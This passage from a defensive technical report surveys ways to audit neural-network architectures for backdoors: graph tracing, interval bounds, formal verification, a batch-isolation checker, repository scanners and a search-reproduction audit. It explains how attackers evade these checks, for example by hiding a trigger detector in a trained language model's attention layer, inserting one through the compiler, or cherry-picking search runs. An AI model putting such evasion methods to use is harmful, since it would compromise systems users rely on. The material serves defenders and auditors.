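The trace finds d and the multiplication that applies it. It also finds the harmless "+ x", because a skip connection that starts at the input has no weights either. Someone still has to decide which reported operations belong in the architecture.

The program should report every fixed operation near the input, not just complete weight-free paths from input to output. The checkerboard network has no such path, because the detector's signal passes through fully connected layers before reaching the output. The GoogLeNet backdoor starts after the last layer with weights, so only the backward trace would find it.

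To reduce the need for judgement, Langford and colleagues suggest banning structures that chain several operations without weights. Exceptions would go on a list of approved combinations. One candidate is Mish, a legitimate activation function composed of simpler ones. They consider a list of forbidden logic gates hopeless because there are far too many possible gates. They would also ban hypernetworks, which generate the weights of another network and could reprogram it completely.

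Some inspection tools omit parts of the model that could reveal a backdoor. Torchviz draws only the components that have parameters, so most trigger detectors do not appear in its diagrams. The standard list of a PyTorch model's modules also leaves out logic gates written as plain arithmetic. Netron displays the full ONNX graph, including these parts. Langford and colleagues recommend examining the compiled graph after all optimisations, but they warn that harmless graphs can also look suspicious. For example, part of YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, looks much like a backdoor.

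An attacker who knows the weights can avoid the trace. In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, Küchler and colleagues place their detector inside the first attention layer of a trained language model. They run the trigger phrase through the model once, add up some of the layer's internal values, and store the sum as a constant for later comparison. The trace stops at learned weights, so it doesn't reach these values. Retraining from scratch would change the values and probably disable the detector, so this gap mainly affects people who use an already trained model.

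### Bounding what each component can produce

Interval bound propagation moves through the graph one operation at a time, calculating the range of values each operation can produce from the range of its inputs. It can bound operations that have no weights before any training, so the method suits an architecture supplied without weights.

For the checkerboard detector, the calculation starts with pixel values between −1 and 1. The term (e^p − 1)^10 then lies between 0 and about 224, and so does its average over a 3×3 region. The same holds for the term that responds to black pixels, so the product of the two averages lies between 0 and about 50,000. The true maximum is only about 12,400. The method overestimates it by ignoring the fact that a region cannot be entirely white and entirely black at once. Either figure would be much larger than the values that networks normally pass between layers.

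A detector made of logic gates would not stand out, because each gate returns 0 or 1 and several common activation functions also return values between 0 and 1. Bounds on a suspicious component's output could still clear it by proving that the output is always 0. This method cannot clear a working detector, which by definition can return 1, but it often fails to clear harmless components as well.

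Interval arithmetic treats repeated uses of the same value as if they were independent. If x lies between −1 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but the method gives a range from −2 to 2. One of Langford and colleagues' example detectors creates the constant 0 by subtracting the input from itself. Bounds are therefore good for finding components with extreme outputs but much less informative about fine-grained logic.

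### Comparing the exported graph with the intended one

A user who has a trusted description of the architecture can compare it with the exported file. Childress and colleagues recommend tools that do this automatically and flag added layers, unexpected gates, direct connections from input to output, and operations that aren't in the original. This would require developers to keep an accurate specification.

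The comparison is well suited to backdoors that a converter or compiler adds, because the added operations appear as a difference between the two graphs. In ImpNet, a published attack, the compiler inserts the detector while the source code stays clean. Uncompromised compilers also merge and replace operations, so the tool has to recognise legitimate rewrites. A comparison that ends at the ONNX file cannot detect changes made by a compiler that runs afterwards.

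Comparing a model's graph with its specification can reveal only what someone added after the specification was written. If the attacker supplied the architecture, the specification contains the backdoor too, and the two graphs match. An architecture found by automated search often has no earlier version to compare it with, because the search produced the first description.

### Formal verification

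Formal verification tries to prove that no input within a defined set makes the model misbehave. Childress and colleagues name two tools, Reluplex and its successor Marabou. For an image x and a small limit ε, such a tool checks the following statement:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in which no pixel value differs from x by more than ε

Here f gives the predicted class. The tool either proves the statement or returns an image that violates it. That image may contain the trigger.

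A small ε excludes most patch triggers. On a scale from −1 to 1, a mid-grey pixel has to change by 1 to become pure black or white, but a limit of 8 brightness levels out of 255 allows a change of only about 0.06. The statement can therefore be true even if the checkerboard would activate a backdoor.

The user could instead let the pixels in one 3×3 patch take any value and keep the rest of the image fixed. The possible patches include the checkerboard, and only 27 values vary (nine pixels in three colours). But a 32×32 image has 30 × 30 = 900 possible patch positions, and each proof covers only one image. Finding a patch that fools the network would not prove that it has a backdoor, since an unrestricted patch may also fool an ordinary network.

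The larger obstacle is the size of modern networks. Each ReLU either passes its input on or returns zero, so n ReLUs whose states are undecided have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs. Verification tools rule out many combinations at once, but in the worst case the work still grows exponentially. Childress and colleagues conclude that the method does not currently scale to large networks with many branches. They add that a proof loses its value if the compiled graph differs from the one the tool examined. A proof about a trained model also has to be repeated after retraining, which changes the weights.

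Better software would not solve the problem entirely, because a verification tool that could always find a triggering input quickly would break the cryptography behind Goldwasser and colleagues' digital-signature backdoor.

### One property that a static check can prove

Küchler and colleagues take a narrower approach. Their attacks work across users in the same batch, so they check for non-interference, which means that each user's output depends only on that user's own input. A program can check this without knowing the trigger, because the property depends on which data can reach each output, not on what the data contain.

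Their Batch Isolation Checker gives every user in the batch a number and attaches it as a label to each value in that user's input. The labels then follow the data through the graph. When an operation combines several values, the result keeps the smallest and the largest of their labels:

(a₁, b₁) ⋆ (a₂, b₂) = (min(a₁, a₂), max(b₁, b₂))

A value that comes only from user 2 has the label (2, 2). Weights have the neutral label (+∞, −∞), so multiplying user 2's value by a weight leaves (2, 2) unchanged. If an operation mixes in a value from user 3, the label becomes (2, 3), and no later combination can make the two numbers equal again. At the end, the checker checks the label of every output value. If each label has the expected user's number twice, the graph cannot leak data between users.

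The checker needs only two numbers per value, whatever the size of the batch. A full list of every user who influenced a value would take far more memory. The two numbers don't record exactly whose data mixed, but the check doesn't require that. An additional marker identifies random values, since the checker has to allow for them being anything.

Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on 1,680 ONNX files from 519 repositories on Hugging Face. It proved that 361 were free of leaks between users and found leaks in 269. It reached no verdict on the remaining 1,050, or 62.5%. A verdict requires a valid file with fixed data sizes, an identifiable batch dimension and a rule for every operation in the graph. Checking took less than 30 minutes even for the most complex models.

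None of the 269 leaks appears to be malicious. All came from DynamicQuantizeLinear, a standard operation that converts values to 8-bit numbers to save memory and time. It sets the spacing between the 256 available levels from the smallest and largest values in the whole batch. Suppose one user's values lie between −1 and 1. If that user is alone in the batch, the spacing is 2/255 ≈ 0.008. If another user's request contains the value 10, the spacing grows to 11/255 ≈ 0.043, so the first user's values are rounded more coarsely, which affects their result. Küchler and colleagues consider such leaks potentially difficult to exploit.

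The guarantee applies only to the input sizes the checker examined, so a user has to check every size in use, because a backdoor could activate only at a particular size. It also assumes that the compiler and the server software work correctly, and it does not cover indirect leaks such as differences in response time. The researchers did not run a detection experiment on their own backdoors, because the checker catches them by construction.

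The 361 proofs also do not rule out backdoors in these models. The checkerboard detector changes only the result for the image that contains the checkerboard, so its labels would be as expected and the checker would certify the network. The checker can test whether one user's data reaches another user's output because that is a precise property of a graph, but nobody has an equally precise definition of "no backdoor" that a program could check.

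### Scanners for public repositories

Several companies scan public model repositories for security problems, including architectural backdoors. The best-known scanner is Guardian, which Protect AI runs on models on Hugging Face. Childress and colleagues report that in about six months Guardian examined 4.47 million model versions and flagged roughly 352,000 issues in 51,700 models.

These totals cover several kinds of detection, although one passage in the survey reads as if they counted only architectural backdoors. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned*, the report behind the figures, also lists detections such as archives that write to the user's file system and files that run suspicious code when opened. The company had recently added four modules, only one of which was for architectural backdoors in TensorFlow models.

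The scanner's database defines architectural backdoors broadly. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT ONNX 200*, which explains the flag for ONNX files, describes them as typically involving a parallel path from the model's input to its output. Skip connections and other ordinary features can also create parallel paths. The page advises users to inspect a flagged model in Netron or contact its creator, so a person makes the final judgement.

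Childress and colleagues single out SoccerTwos.onnx, which controls a player in a simulated football game built with ML-Agents, a toolkit for training game characters. Guardian labels the file as suspicious because of an architectural backdoor. One file with this name is in *ML-Agents-SoccerTwos-Bad*, a repository belonging to ThomasSimonini, a member of Hugging Face's staff. Hugging Face marks that file as suspicious but doesn't give the reason on the file list.

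Similar files from other people have the same mark. In Segamboam's *poca-SoccerTwos*, ONNX files saved at different points in training are marked suspicious, while the PyTorch files saved alongside them are marked safe. Palo Alto Networks' *dyingc / ppo-SnowballTarget* and *crowbarmassage / ppo-Pyramids* list two more game characters that received the architectural-backdoor flag in October 2024. These users probably did not all plant backdoors independently. A harmless pattern that the toolkit's exporter adds to every model, or a compromised exporter, would explain the flags more simply, but no published analysis settles the question.

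At least one developer has publicly disputed a flag. In the Hugging Face discussion *security warning on model.onnx*, the user hugging-joe asked The Minish Lab about a warning on its model potion-base-8M. The Minish Lab replied that it believed the warning was a false positive and linked to its export code, which it said contained no suspicious branches. Anyone can check this by running the code and comparing the resulting graph with the published file.

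JFrog, a competing security company, says that existing scanners on Hugging Face produce many false positives. It has a commercial interest in saying so, and the claim is about model scanning in general. JFrog has its own category for architectural backdoors, described in *ONNX model with architectural backdoor causing unexpected outputs*, but the description gives only hypothetical examples.

Childress and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no public analysis had shown anyone triggering a flagged branch, so they treated the findings as suspicious rather than confirmed. Another passage of their survey contradicts this by calling some of the findings confirmed. No public demonstration seems to have appeared by October 2026, although one on a single model could easily go unnoticed. The scanner still issues the flag, and Palo Alto Networks' *nvidia / GEAR-SONIC* shows it on an NVIDIA model scanned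 on 27 July 2026. For now, a flag is a reason to look at the graph, and the number of flags is not a reliable measure of how common architectural backdoors are.

### An architecture with nothing out of place

Automated search makes architectures harder to inspect by eye. Langford and colleagues note that searched networks are often full of unusual connections and unexplained numbers, because the search balances accuracy against speed, memory and the limits of particular hardware. Their example is MobileNetV3, a compact image network whose definition contains a table of 15 rows with six numbers each. Participants in the user study often found such numbers suspicious, but reviewers learn to ignore them where they are normal. NVIDIA's searched language model, described earlier, activates between 4 and 18 experts depending on the layer, and nobody could tell from the list of values alone whether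 one of them served another purpose. An attacker can also rewrite an ordinary network to look like the product of a search.

By contrast, a reviewer can read the EVAS cell's six ordinary connections in seconds, but none of the checks described here would find anything wrong with it. A trace from the input would stop at the initial convolution, which sits between the image and the cells. The cell contains no logic gates and no component with extreme fixed outputs. The exported graph would match the architecture that the search returned, and each image's result depends only on that image. Formal verification might find images that fool the trained network, but it would find them for ordinary networks too.

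These checks look for parts that do not belong in the graph, and the EVAS cell has none. A rule against its operations would exclude most of the search space. A rule against its general layout would also reject the other 31 cells with the same skip connection and different convolutions, most of which are much harder to attack. Only a rule against the exact cell would separate it from those 31, and someone could write that rule only after measuring how easy the cell is to exploit.

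For this small search space, researchers could in principle publish a table of every cell's attack success rate, as Dong and colleagues did for accuracy. A user could then look up a cell before training it, although each entry would require training a classifier and a trigger generator, preferably several times. Such a table isn't feasible for a space of 10¹⁸ architectures, so a user has to train and attack the particular architecture they want to check.

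## What an audit of an AutoML pipeline would check

An auditor who trains and attacks a delivered architecture can measure how easy it is to exploit. That test can still miss a built-in trigger detector, because a trigger generator may never find the right pattern. It also does not show how the supplier arrived at the architecture, or whether the deployed software still runs the same one. A full audit therefore has to answer four questions:

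| Question | Evidence | Attack it would catch | Attack it would miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the declared search produce this architecture? | Code, settings, seeds, a log of all candidates, a rerun | An architecture from elsewhere, passed off as a search result | A weak architecture that the declared search really returns | One or more repeats of the search |
| Were the search space, objective and data as declared? | List of operations, scoring code, file hashes, recomputed scores | Added blocks, a hidden bonus for exploitability, altered data | A weakness made of permitted operations | Reading code and recomputing some scores |
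| Is the architecture unusually exploitable? | Attack success on retrained copies, compared with alternatives | A searched-for weakness, whoever caused it | A trigger detector whose pattern the test does not find | Dozens of training runs |
| Is the deployed graph the approved one? | A second build, hashes, a graph comparison | Operations that a converter or compiler added | Any flaw already in the approved graph | A repeat build and a review of the differences |

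No standard or paper appears to describe this whole audit. It combines recommendations from Childress et al. and Langford et al. with the tests that Pang et al. ran on the EVAS cell. An auditor would also check the graph for trigger detectors, as described earlier.

### Reproducing the declared search

A statement such as "We ran an evolutionary search on CIFAR-10" is too vague to check. Dong and colleagues point out that NAS studies differ in their search spaces, in how they train the chosen architecture and in how they split off validation data. *GreenFactory* adds preprocessing and random seeds to the list. In the benchmark by Dong and colleagues, for example, a search on CIFAR-10 trains on 25,000 images, validates on another 25,000 and scores each candidate after 12 epochs, while the final accuracies come from 200 epochs. If a supplier leaves out one of these details, an auditor can't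 tell which architecture the search should have selected.

The auditor also needs a record of the candidates. According to Childress and colleagues, commercial NAS services rarely provide a log that outsiders can verify. They propose a hash-chained log as a direction for research. A hash function H turns any data into a short fingerprint, and each record in the log includes the fingerprint of the one before:

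hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, graphᵢ, seedᵢ, scoreᵢ)

If the supplier later changes one record, every following fingerprint changes too, so anyone who kept the last fingerprint can detect the change. The log takes little storage, since a search like EVAS needs only about 4,050 short records.

A supplier could build a valid hash chain over a completely invented log that ends with the desired architecture, so the auditor has to recompute some of the scores. If 10% of the records are false, a random sample of 30 will miss them all only about 4% of the time. But if the supplier falsified only the winner's score, a random sample of 30 out of 4,050 has less than a 1% chance of including it. The auditor should always recompute the scores of the winner and its closest competitors. In an evolutionary search, the auditor can also trace the winner's ancestors and check that each one differs from its parent by a single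 permitted mutation.

An exact rerun would not catch a supplier who ran the search many times without tampering with it, then published the run that ended with the most exploitable architecture. If 1% of runs produce an architecture that exploitable, 300 runs have a 95% chance of producing at least one. Every record in the published log would be true, and a rerun with the supplier's seed would give the same result. The auditor should therefore choose new seeds after receiving the code, run the search with them, and compare the delivered architecture with the results.

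### Checking the search space, objective and data

Childress and colleagues suggest that search software should declare a list of permitted modules, and that any layer outside the list should fail the audit. The list for Dong and colleagues' search space has five entries. The list should identify modules by a hash of their code as well as by name, because a module called "skip connection" could do more than pass on its input.

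The auditor can check the objective by writing an independent version of the scoring code and comparing its results with the log, but a small hidden bonus is hard to find this way. If an architecture's accuracy varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, a bonus of about 0.41 points, as in the earlier example of a tampered objective, is only 1.4 standard deviations and could easily be mistaken for chance variation. The auditor would do better to repeat the training with the logged seed on the same kind of hardware, which should reproduce the score almost exactly, or to read the scoring code and everything it loads.

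For public data, the auditor can compare the file hashes with those of the original release. For private data, the auditor has to check a sample of images and labels by hand. This check has a lower priority than the others because poisoned data changed the accuracy of the architectures only slightly in the experiments so far. However, nobody measured its effect on exploitability.

### Checking the deployed graph

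A deterministic build always produces the same file, bit for bit, from the same source and settings, so the auditor can rebuild the approved graph and compare its hash with that of the file being audited. If the build is not deterministic, the hashes will differ even when nothing is wrong, and the auditor has to compare the graphs operation by operation.

A second build with the same compromised compiler would contain the same added operations. Childress and colleagues recommend diverse double-compiling, which tests the compiler itself. The auditor builds the suspect compiler from its source code with an independent compiler, uses the result to compile that source code again, and compares the output with the suspect compiler's program file. If the suspect compiler has not been compromised and the builds are deterministic, the two files match. The test requires the compiler's source code,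 which is not always public.

The check also has to run at every release, because production systems often re-optimise a model each time they deploy it. Even then, a malicious chip could change what the approved graph does. Childress and colleagues treat hardware as a separate problem that signed and reproducible builds do not solve.

### A worked example with 15,625 cells

Suppose a supplier delivers the EVAS cell and declares that an evolutionary search for accuracy on CIFAR-10 found it in the space of Dong and colleagues. The following protocol is an inference from published parts, and nobody appears to have run it:

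1. Replay the search with the supplier's seed, then run it 500 times with new seeds.
2. Look up the delivered cell's accuracy and rank it against the whole space and against the results of the 500 runs.
3. Compute EVAS's proxy score for every distinct cell and rank the delivered cell by it.
4. Choose about nine baselines, including cells that the new runs returned, close variants of the delivered cell, and ResNet18.
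5. Train five pairs of classifiers for each architecture from scratch on clean data, with a different seed for each classifier.
6. In each pair, train a trigger generator against one classifier, freeze it, and measure its attack success rate on the other.
7. Compare the average rates using a rule chosen before the test.

The first two steps take little computation. Because Dong and colleagues published the accuracy of every cell, an evolutionary search takes only seconds, and they ran each such search 500 times. If a search with the supplier's seed does not return the EVAS cell, the declaration is false or incomplete. If none of the 500 new runs returns the cell, the search probably returns it in fewer than 0.6% of runs. That alone proves little, because many cells have similar accuracy and the search may return each one only rarely.

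A DARTS search would be harder to replay, because the auditor would still have to train the supernet even with the published accuracies. Dong and colleagues ran each search of this kind only three times, but their results still allow a plausibility check. On CIFAR-10, DARTS produced cells full of skip connections, so if a supplier declared a DARTS search and delivered a cell with five convolutions, the auditor would ask for an explanation.

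Ranking every cell by EVAS's score takes about 6,500 calculations, around 1.6 times as many as the attacker's search. The EVAS cell's rank in the whole space is unknown, but the evidence comes from the retraining in steps 5 and 6, regardless of rank.

That retraining takes the most compute. Ten architectures with five pairs each require 100 classifiers and 50 trigger generators. Each pair needs a new generator because one unusually good generator, reused across pairs, could make an architecture look weak in all five measurements.

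The auditor can start from the generator settings in the EVAS paper. EVAS trains the mask generator for 25 epochs and the pattern generator for 10. It also lists a "backdoor probability" and a "cross-trigger probability" of 0.1 each but doesn't explain how these apply when the classifier learns only from clean images, so the auditor would have to check the published code. The test should also limit how much of an image the generator may change, with the same limit for every architecture, since EVAS sets none.

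### What the published results would show

Pang and colleagues ran a retraining test that resembles steps 5 and 6, but they measured each architecture only once. Their results can illustrate what the audit would find if we assume a certain amount of variation between measurements.

The only evidence about this variation comes from two cells that probably appear twice in the EVAS paper. One cell's two results differ by 5.5 points and the other's by 5.8, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4 points. This estimate is very rough, and it comes from generators that attacked the classifier they were trained on. Rates on a retrained classifier may vary more.

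Suppose the auditor flags an architecture if its attack success rate is clearly more than 10 points above that of the most exploitable baseline. "Clearly" means that the whole 95% confidence interval for the gap lies above 10. The threshold is only an example. If five pairs per architecture averaged exactly the published values, with a standard deviation of 4 points, the results would be:

| Dataset | EVAS cell | Most exploitable baseline | Gap | 95% interval | Result |
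|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64.57% | 45.02% (random cell II) | 19.6 points | 13.7 to 25.4 | Flagged |
| CIFAR-100 | 49.47% | 44.39% (ResNet18) | 5.1 points | −0.8 to 10.9 | No verdict |

The difference is clear on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the data would be compatible with anything from no difference to one slightly above the threshold. Ten pairs would narrow the CIFAR-100 interval to between 1.3 and 8.8 points. The auditor would then know that the EVAS cell is more exploitable than the baselines on CIFAR-100, but would not flag it under this rule.

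If the standard deviation is 8 points instead of 4, the audit needs many more runs:

| Finding | Pairs per architecture, deviation of 4 points | Pairs per architecture, deviation of 8 points |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: gap above 10 points | 3 | 7 |
| CIFAR-100: any gap at all | 7 | 21 |

More test images would hardly help. With 10,000 images, the choice of images adds only about half a percentage point of uncertainty to each rate, far less than the differences between training runs. An auditor with a limited budget should use more pairs and fewer baselines.

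An auditor who tested the cell only on CIFAR-100 might approve it, even though it is much weaker than the baselines on CIFAR-10. The auditor should therefore test it on the customer's own task where possible, and on at least one public dataset that has existing results for other architectures.

### Large search spaces and searches that nobody can repeat

The auditor cannot rank every architecture in a space of 10¹⁸ but can compare the delivered one with a random sample. If 299 random architectures all have a higher proxy score, the delivered one is among the lowest 1% with 95% confidence, however large the space is. Random architectures are a weak comparison because a search for accuracy may favour structures unlike theirs. The auditor should also compare the delivered architecture with those found by new runs of the search and with variants that differ from it in one operation.

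EVAS's score has been tried only on small image classifiers, so an auditor of a language model could not rely on it. Retraining many copies of a large model from scratch would also cost too much. Testing versions with fewer or narrower layers would be affordable, but nobody seems to have shown that a weakness in a small version predicts one in the full model.

Some searches give a different result each time even with the same seed, because parallel processors can add numbers in a different order and tiny rounding differences grow during training. A search with a time limit also examines more candidates on a faster machine, so the log should record how many it examined. If an exact rerun is impossible, the auditor can repeat the search several times and check whether the delivered architecture is typical of the results in accuracy, structure and exploitability. This is weaker evidence, because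 a supplier could substitute any architecture that looks typical.

Another option is to have several parties run the search from the beginning. Childress and colleagues describe this for outsourced training, where cloud providers that do not collude run the same job and compare intermediate results. Two providers could run one search the same way and compare their logs record by record. This could expose a dishonest provider, but not a flaw in the search code they were given, because both would reproduce it. It also doubles the cost unless they repeat only part of the search.

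### Suppliers who withhold the search

If a supplier withholds the search code and the log as trade secrets, the auditor cannot establish where the architecture came from or what the search rewarded. The audit should report these questions as unanswered, not mark them as passed. The auditor can still test exploitability and compare the graphs, since these checks need only the architecture and the deployed file.

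If the supplier will not fully disclose the search, an independent reviewer could inspect it at the supplier's offices under a confidentiality agreement. The supplier could also keep a hash-chained log of the search and publish the final hash when it delivers the architecture. The hash reveals nothing about the search, but if a dispute later forced the supplier to open the log, a reviewer could check it against the hash and detect any changes made since delivery.

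### Honest architectures that fail and attackers who know the test

An architecture without a backdoor can fail the exploitability test. In their earlier study of AutoML, Pang and colleagues found that ordinary searched networks were generally easier to attack than hand-designed ones, so the test result depends heavily on the baselines. After retraining on CIFAR-10, random cell II had an attack success rate 13.9 points above ResNet18's, though nobody had selected it for weakness. With ResNet18 as the only baseline, a threshold of 10 points could have flagged this cell too.

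The auditor should therefore report two comparisons. Comparing the architecture with others of similar accuracy from the same search space shows whether it is unusual for that kind of search. Comparing it with established hand-designed networks shows whether the user would be safer with one of those. An architecture that does badly only in the second comparison is a poor choice for a security-sensitive product, but gives no particular reason to suspect the supplier. A sound architecture can also fail a test by chance. If a test wrongly flags 5% of sound architectures, an organisation that audits 100 of them should expect about five false alarms.

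Attackers who know the test can run it themselves and publish only an architecture that passes. The proxy score is especially unreliable for clearing an architecture. Among the 25 cells with published scores, the one with the third-highest attack success rate (60.71%) has only the ninth-lowest score. Auditors should therefore always run the attack on retrained copies, even when the score is high.

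The auditor can make the test less predictable by choosing the seeds, target classes, baselines and some of the datasets after the supplier has delivered the architecture. Using several trigger generator designs would also help, because an architecture may resist one but not another. These measures cannot guarantee that the auditor finds a weakness, but they force an attacker to find an architecture that looks ordinary under many different attacks, which leaves the attacker less to exploit.

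### Replacing operations or choosing another architecture

A user can replace an architecture that fails the audit without knowing why it failed. For the EVAS cell, changing one operation may be enough. In the swapping experiment described earlier, replacing the 1×1 convolution between nodes 1 and 2 with a 3×3 convolution lowered attack success on the weakest cell by about 30 points, with no loss of accuracy.

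The change makes the network larger. A 3×3 convolution has nine times as many weights as a 1×1 convolution with the same number of channels. The cell appears five times each with 16, 32 and 64 channels, so the number of added weights is

5 × (9 − 1) × (16² + 32² + 64²) = 215,040

The convolutions in the original cells have 564,480 weights, so the repair adds 38%. Other replacements keep the size down but also change the cell's accuracy and exploitability in ways that only a new test can measure. Since the published figures come from single runs, even the repaired cell needs the retraining test before anyone uses it.

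Choosing a different architecture is often simpler. After retraining, ResNet18 was more accurate and less exploitable than the EVAS cell on both datasets. However, it has about 11 million weights, so it may not fit if the search was for a compact network to run on a small device.

A built-in trigger detector needs a different remedy. Childress and colleagues recommend removing the suspicious branch, testing the attack again, and looking for more branches if the attack still succeeds, say, 40% of the time. That rule makes sense for a known, fixed trigger, but it would not work with a trigger generator. Generators often succeed on ordinary networks too, so an auditor could keep looking for branches that do not exist.

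Langford and colleagues propose a "weight sandbox" for when nobody can locate the detector. The user adds trainable layers before the network's input and after its output, and the input layers distort the trigger before it reaches the detector. In their experiments, even simple convolutional layers disrupted the backdoors. They call the loss of accuracy negligible in one passage and minor in another, and say the sandbox only partially disables the backdoors. Nobody appears to have tested it on the EVAS cell. It might help against an attacker who doesn't know about the added layers, but one who does could train the generator on a copy of the network that includes them.

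### Standards and legal duties

Current guidance covers only parts of this audit. Childress and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the EU AI Act and the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) call for provenance but contain no clauses on the integrity of an architecture. The NIST framework is also voluntary.

Two requirements in the AI Act could apply to architectures found by automated search. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to protect them against attacks, and lists data poisoning, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples and "model flaws". An architecture that is unusually easy to exploit could count as a model flaw. Providers must also document the main design choices and the reasons for them, which could include the use of an architecture search. Neither requirement specifically calls for a search log,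 a rerun or a comparison with other architectures. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning gives auditors a common vocabulary but not an audit procedure.

Model signing addresses the narrower problem of whether a model's files have changed since the supplier signed them. The supplier computes a hash of the files and signs it with a secret key, and the user checks the signature with the matching public key. This check would detect changes made to the graph on its way to the user, provided that the signature covers the architecture as well as the weights. It would not detect a backdoor in an architecture that an EVAS attacker publishes under their own name, because the attacker can sign it like any other supplier.

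Langford and colleagues argue that provenance should extend beyond data and weights to architectures and even their individual components. A bill of materials, which lists the components of a software product, could record this information. Childress and colleagues suggest certification programmes modelled on such lists. To support the audit described here, an entry for a searched architecture would have to include:

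- the version of the search code and the list of permitted operations
- the scoring code and the data, each with a hash
- the seeds and the number of candidates examined
- the last fingerprint of the search log
- the hash of the approved graph and the version of the compiler

Such a list would make the supplier's claims specific enough to check, but someone would still have to check them. Childress and colleagues propose accredited certifiers for this, as well as mandatory pre-market inspections of models for vehicles and medical devices. They also note that it is unclear whether the model's provider, the compiler's vendor or the maintainer of a software library would be liable for a hidden backdoor. Until the law settles this, a customer can write the supplier's duties into the purchase contract, including the duty to share the search log and to let the customer rerun the search with new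 seeds.
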